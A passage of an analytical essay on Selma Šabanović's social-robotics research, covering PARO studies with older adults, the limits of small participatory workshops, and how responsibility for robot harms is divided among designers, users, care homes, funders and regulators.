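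The collar's data may also reveal more than people expect. The team could predict changes in the women's depression status with about 74 per cent accuracy by combining the collar's light, sound and movement readings with data from the activity trackers. That figure is uncertain because there were only ten participants. If it holds up in larger groups, someone who agrees to let a robot record when her lights are on would also be letting it estimate how depressed she is.

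Seven of the eight clinicians wanted the robot to identify patterns of behaviour, and five wanted it to recognise emotions and patterns of speech. Five saw its sensors as a way to check whether patients were meeting their goals. A patient might gladly share her sleep data with a therapist but still object to a robot that reports whether she has been out for her walk.

Randall and colleagues also point out that people who know how to protect their privacy from an obvious sensor may be less wary of a social robot, because its social presence can obscure who receives the data. They present this as a risk, but then suggest that it could make sensors on such robots "particularly useful", since patients might not try to hide their behaviour. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with participatory design, because the women asked to control who saw their data, which they can't do if the monitoring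 works best when they have stopped thinking about it.

### Who is missing from the workshop

*How did COVID-19 pandemic affect the older adults’ needs for robot technologies* notes that participatory workshops tend to be small because they take a long time. The ten women in the PARO study all came through one clinic, and although the researchers tried to recruit men, none volunteered. The sensor data showed that women without pets used PARO significantly more than women with pets. The finding is plausible and useful for deciding whom to offer a robot, but it comes from comparing four women with six.

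Whether a small group is enough depends on what the researchers want to know. One participant can reveal that a robot can feel like a burden, which a survey of a thousand people might miss if it didn't ask. But ten volunteers can't show how common that reaction is, or what older people with depression want in general. In 2010, Šabanović argued for participation because it brings more values and points of view into design. Small groups can do that, but they are a weak basis for recommending one design to everybody.

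*Give it Time* (Hsu, Stafford and colleagues, 2024), a more recent study from her lab, examines what older adults learn over repeated co-design sessions and how this helps them give constructive feedback. The approach makes sense because people who have never lived with a robot can hardly be expected to design one in a single session. But it probably also makes participants less representative, since fewer people can commit to many sessions, and those who do will come to know far more about robots than the older adults they represent.

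Volunteers in design sessions are usually prospective users, but a robot also affects the people around them. In her 2025 chapter, Šabanović describes a documentary about an older woman in a German nursing home who became close to her PARO. The robot annoyed other residents, and she grew more distant from them. Designers who consulted only her would probably have considered the robot a success.

One approach in the handbook by Lupetti and colleagues reaches people who never volunteered. Mads Bødker and two students drove a remote-controlled robot around a pedestrian area at Copenhagen Business School and had it behave strangely, for example by getting stuck or blocking the path. They recorded 338 encounters and interviewed some of the passers-by, who saw the robot as entertainment, a threat or a pet. The researchers did not tell people about the experiment beforehand, which kept the reactions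 natural but made people part of it before they could agree to take part.

Šabanović values such studies partly because of her own experience. She recalls standing in her fenced garden with her husband and two children, all looking up at a stranger's drone and rethinking where their private space ended. The passers-by in Copenhagen could at least tell someone what they thought of the robot, although they had no say in whether it was there.

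## How she divides responsibility among designers, users and institutions

The researchers in Copenhagen drove their robot by remote control, so anyone it bumped into could soon have found out who was responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign for a companion robot that a company built, a manager bought and a care worker put in a resident's lap. Šabanović does not seem to have set out a theory of how to divide it, so any account of her view is a reconstruction, based mostly on the 2010 paper.

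### The designer and the "wicked problem"

Šabanović describes industrial robots as a well-defined problem for their designers, who could specify speed, strength and error rate and then see whether the robot worked. A social robot can do everything its engineers intended and still fail with people. She therefore suggests treating social robotics as a "wicked problem", an idea she takes from the design theorist Richard Buchanan. Such a problem has no complete list of rules or conditions and can be explained in several ways, and work on it does not run in a straight line from definition to solution. The designer also "must accept full responsibility for the results of the design".

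This last condition makes sense given the others. When something goes wrong, an engineer can defend a design by showing that it met a complete specification. That excuse is weaker if no specification could have been complete, because somebody chose what to include. If the androids that the Osaka researcher imagined for towns that are losing residents made the remaining people lonelier, the designers could not defend the androids just by saying that they held the five-minute conversations they were built for.

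But "full" responsibility is hard to reconcile with mutual shaping. If a robot's success depends on its setting and on the people who deal with it, much of the result is not the designer's doing. Šabanović's later view that design continues during use adds to the problem. It implies that the nursing staff who devised new uses for PARO were designers too, and it would be absurd to hold them fully responsible for the robot.

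She mentions full responsibility only in passing and doesn't say whether the designer is an engineer, a team or a company. She most plausibly means that designers have a continuing duty to study the setting, test the robot there and change it when it goes wrong. That duty is demanding, but it doesn't require blaming them for everything that happens afterwards.

### A say for users

Šabanović argues that stakeholders should help decide what robots are for and how people use them, partly because stakeholders have tacit knowledge of the setting, such as what a nurse knows about a ward but has never written down. She also quotes the technology scholars Robin Williams and David Edge, who see early involvement as offering "moments at which accountability and control could be exercised", so giving users a say is partly a way to hold designers to account.

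This gives users a right to take part without making them answerable for the result. An older woman who attends three workshops has not agreed to whatever the company later sells, and the company would be misusing her help if it answered her complaint by saying it had consulted her. Šabanović does not discuss this risk.

Šabanović notes that some roboticists expected users to find the applications that the field still lacked. Giving people a say in what a robot is for is different from selling them an unfinished product and leaving them to work out what to do with it, but the two can look alike in practice because users come up with the ideas in both cases.

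### Who sets the aims

Šabanović criticizes the field as a whole because a small group of university, company and government researchers, together with funding agencies, decides which projects are worthwhile, where the field should go and how to judge the results. Her criticism also limits what one can fairly demand of individual designers, since a doctoral student who builds a companion robot because a grant pays for one has made few of the important choices.

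Even so, nearly all the paper's recommendations are for designers. She doesn't say what funders should do differently. They could, for example, pay for a study of care homes before anyone proposes a robot, or have care workers help assess funding applications.

Her later work with others goes somewhat further. In *Robots for good* (2023), Šabanović, Charisi and colleagues proposed ten questions for reflecting on whether a robotics project does good. She then helped organise a workshop on the subject for the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Zheng reports in *Defining the Good in Robotics for Good* that participants called for regulation that anticipates problems, more time for testing before deployment and long-term funding to study the effects. They also asked why a robot should be used at all, since other solutions might need fewer resources.

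These are the workshop's conclusions, not hers alone, but they include tasks for regulators and funders. However, the workshop drew on much the same small group she had criticised. The speakers Zheng names were academics and robot developers, including PARO's creator, Takanori Shibata, and the chief scientist at Honda's research institute in Japan. They know a great deal about robots, but some also have a stake in what the standards will require.

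A talk by Ginevra Castellano of Uppsala University showed why the question about alternatives matters. She had interviewed people about using a robot to screen for depression around childbirth. Screening by robot could save time and carry less stigma, but it could also make patients feel abandoned by the health system. A better robot might not solve that, because the feeling comes from the health service's decision to send a robot.

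### What a nursing home made of PARO

The most detailed evidence about institutions comes from the three-month study in which researchers left PARO in the public areas of a nursing home. This study appears to be the basis for *Interaction expands function* (2015), Wan-Ling Chang and Šabanović's paper on how people in a nursing home shaped what PARO became.

The home was part of an American retirement community and housed long-term residents with cognitive impairment and people recovering after a hospital stay. Chang and colleagues spent two weeks learning its routines before they put PARO out, either in the lobby or in an activity area beside the main hallway. They recorded what people did minute by minute and interviewed some of them. *Observational study of naturalistic interactions with the socially assistive robot PARO* (Chang, Sabanovic and Huber, 2014) also describes the method, which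 combined coding behaviour on the spot with counting the people who interacted.

The home's routines affected who met PARO. Staff made up 55 per cent of the people present and residents only 19 per cent, although the researchers had expected plenty of residents because staff usually seated those with dementia in the public areas during the day. Many residents were asleep or staring at the television. The area was noisy, and many residents had poor sight or hearing. One woman who walked the hallways several times a day for her rehabilitation passed PARO for weeks before she noticed it, and then she was excited to meet it.

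The people around PARO also affected how residents responded to it. Staff asked the researchers about the robot, watched others use it and began showing residents how to pet it. One woman with late-stage dementia and severe hearing loss had shown no interest until they did so. Her family later encouraged her too, and she eventually discussed PARO with other residents at the table. Another resident took an interest mainly when someone talked to her about it. A newcomer heard a resident chatting to the robot and told her, "You are a nut!" After the resident left, the newcomer petted PARO and asked it where it came from.

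This is good evidence that staff, relatives and routines help determine what a robot does. Designers are still partly responsible, since Chang and colleagues also blame PARO's confusing movements for some of the failures. But the study leaves out the decisions for which a nursing home is most clearly responsible. The researchers supplied the robot and chose when to put it out, so the home's managers did not have to choose it over something else or find the staff time to make it useful.

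Influencing an outcome also does not make someone responsible for it. A care worker who showed a resident how to pet PARO influenced what happened next, but she had not chosen the robot and probably had little control over the noise or the number of staff on duty. Because many residents needed this kind of help, a home that bought PARO to save staff time might instead have given staff another task.

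### Who gains and who bears the costs

People who make predictions about robots often treat society as a single whole. Šabanović quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected accelerating technical progress to solve poverty, disease and the digital divide. She objects that such optimists hardly consider how robots might affect different parts of society differently, and her complaint about the upper-middle-class customer is part of this objection. They also overlook technological disasters such as Bhopal.

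She infers her charge from what the forecasts leave out, and it isn't quite fair to Kurzweil, who does mention the poor. But he assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the benefits will reach them without anyone having to make sure they do. Cost is an obvious obstacle. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Robot?*, asked people about robots that coach users in mental wellbeing. One participant said that price affects whom such a robot helps, and that without dialogue relevant to everyone "it can only talk about yoga and green juice".

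The textbook she co-wrote is closer to the optimists on jobs. Bartneck and colleagues write that robots improve productivity and so help to raise our standard of living. In 2010 she had criticised Rodney Brooks for much the same argument. They expect robots to replace some jobs and create many new ones, particularly for highly trained professionals. They acknowledge that some people who lose their jobs will be unable to retrain, perhaps because they can't afford to. But they call this a challenge for society and do not say what an employer owes the workers it replaces. If the new jobs go mainly to the highly trained, a rise in average living standards will not compensate the people who lost their jobs.

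The book's treatment of schools has a similar weakness. Teachers feared that robots would take up their time and attention, and primary school teachers were particularly reluctant to have them. Bartneck and colleagues report that the main predictor of a favourable attitude was "technology commitment", roughly an openness to new technology. That may be so, but it attributes the objection to the teachers' disposition, when they may have been right about the extra work.

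The textbook is better on power in the workplace. Bartneck and colleagues, summarising a feminist approach to HRI by Katie Winkle and others, distinguish the managers who decide to buy robots from the factory workers who have to use them. Companies have good reason to listen to their customers, but these workers are not the customers. A robot that speeds up production may please the manager but make the workers' jobs worse. Asking workers about the robot's shape or voice would do little about that. They would need a say in whether to buy it and how fast it runs, which its designers usually can't give them.

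Other unequal effects are unintended. Studies in HRI, like those in many other fields, rely on participants from Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic societies. A review of HRI conference papers from 2006 to 2021 also found that men were overrepresented. Robots tested mainly on these groups may work less well for other people, and the researchers may never find out.

Users also bring their own prejudices. Bartneck and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to decide quickly whether to shoot robots that appeared armed or unarmed. The results resembled earlier findings of racial bias against people, with the robot's colour taking the place of skin colour. Designers didn't create that prejudice, but they choose the robot's colour. Avoiding obvious cues doesn't fully solve the problem, since even robots designed to be gender-neutral can activate harmful stereotypes.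 It is reasonable to expect designers to test for such effects, and funders could make such tests a condition of their grants.

### Who answers when a robot does harm

Head movements that PARO's designers had programmed upset R-E, the resident who asked the robot whether it was mad at her. Researchers had put the robot on the table, and the home had agreed to have it there. Her distress was brief, but if a robot harmed someone seriously, each of these parties could blame the others. Mutual shaping explains how they all contributed, but not which of them should apologise, pay compensation or change something.

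Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, discuss several such "responsibility gaps", a term they take from earlier work. The gaps include a culpability gap, over who is to blame, and an active responsibility gap, over who takes care to prevent harm. Šabanović's proposals mostly address the second. She wants designers and users to think about consequences early, which could prevent some harm but leaves open what happens when they fail.

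The roadmap, which she did not co-write, assigns duties by role. Universities should teach engineers ethics, companies should assess risks and train users, and governments should make and enforce rules. For accountability, Araiza-Illan and colleagues want every decision and change to be traceable to a specific actor, from design and preparation for deployment through updates, operation and maintenance. They hold designers, developers and integrators accountable even for the reasons for creating a prototype. An independent organisation would check the prototype's hardware, software, risk assessment and documents, and test it under normal and abnormal conditions.

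Tracing decisions would work well for a faulty update, which has an author and a date. It would work less well for R-E, because the movements that upset her might have charmed someone else, and an inspector could easily have passed them. Still, the approach is compatible with Šabanović's view and would make it more useful. Each party could answer for what it had the power to change: PARO's makers for its movements, the researchers for leaving it out with no one there to help, and the home for where its residents spend the day. Šabanović does not propose this rule, but it would stop each party from using shared responsibility as an excuse.

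Ownership offers another way to assign duties. Axelsson and colleagues held workshops with 22 people in Cambridge: six visitors to a science festival, twelve attendees at a conference for women in computer science and four scholars interested in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors tried a short exercise with a robot, while the others watched a video of one. All then filled in a form about ethical issues. The form did not ask about employers or institutions, but participants raised them anyway.

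The four scholars said they would not use a wellbeing robot if their employer had access to the data. They feared surveillance and being required to use the robot so that their employer could claim high standards of staff wellbeing. One described this as having to "perform a type of wellness". They thought a robot owned by a healthcare provider might be different. They were four academics discussing a robot none of them had at work, so their views are little evidence of how common the fear is. But their point is a good one, since the same robot could be a help or a means of control depending on who owns it.

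Participants often used "owning the robot" as shorthand for owning its data, but the two can have different owners. A nursing home, for example, may own a robot whose manufacturer keeps the recordings. Axelsson and colleagues want developers to document, before deployment, who owns the robot and who owns its data, whether the robot is safe, whom they built it for and with, and why a robot is needed. This would help people decide whether to use the robot, but it would not settle who is liable if the robot harms them.

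Regulation and standards could settle more questions of responsibility, but Axelsson and colleagues find gaps in both. The international safety standard for personal care robots does not appear to cover psychological and emotional safety, and it excludes robots that are medical devices, which have strict rules of their own. The regulation of wellbeing applications of artificial intelligence is unclear. A companion robot could therefore meet the standard and still distress its user when someone takes it away.

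The European Union's AI Act contains prohibitions concerning manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerability due to age or disability. Axelsson and colleagues think the Act deals with some of the problems participants raised but may leave gaps for AI that interacts socially. These prohibitions matter for companion robots because the people who use them are often the least able to protect themselves. Bartneck and colleagues worry that companies could use talking robots to influence what people say and buy. They want safeguards against such influence but also want users to learn to resist it. A healthy adult may be able to learn this, but someone with dementia probably can't, so the duty to protect that person has to fall on the company that sells the robot and the care home that decides to use it. A ban only rules out certain products and practices, so the person or their family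 would still need to know who must pay compensation if a lawful robot caused harm.
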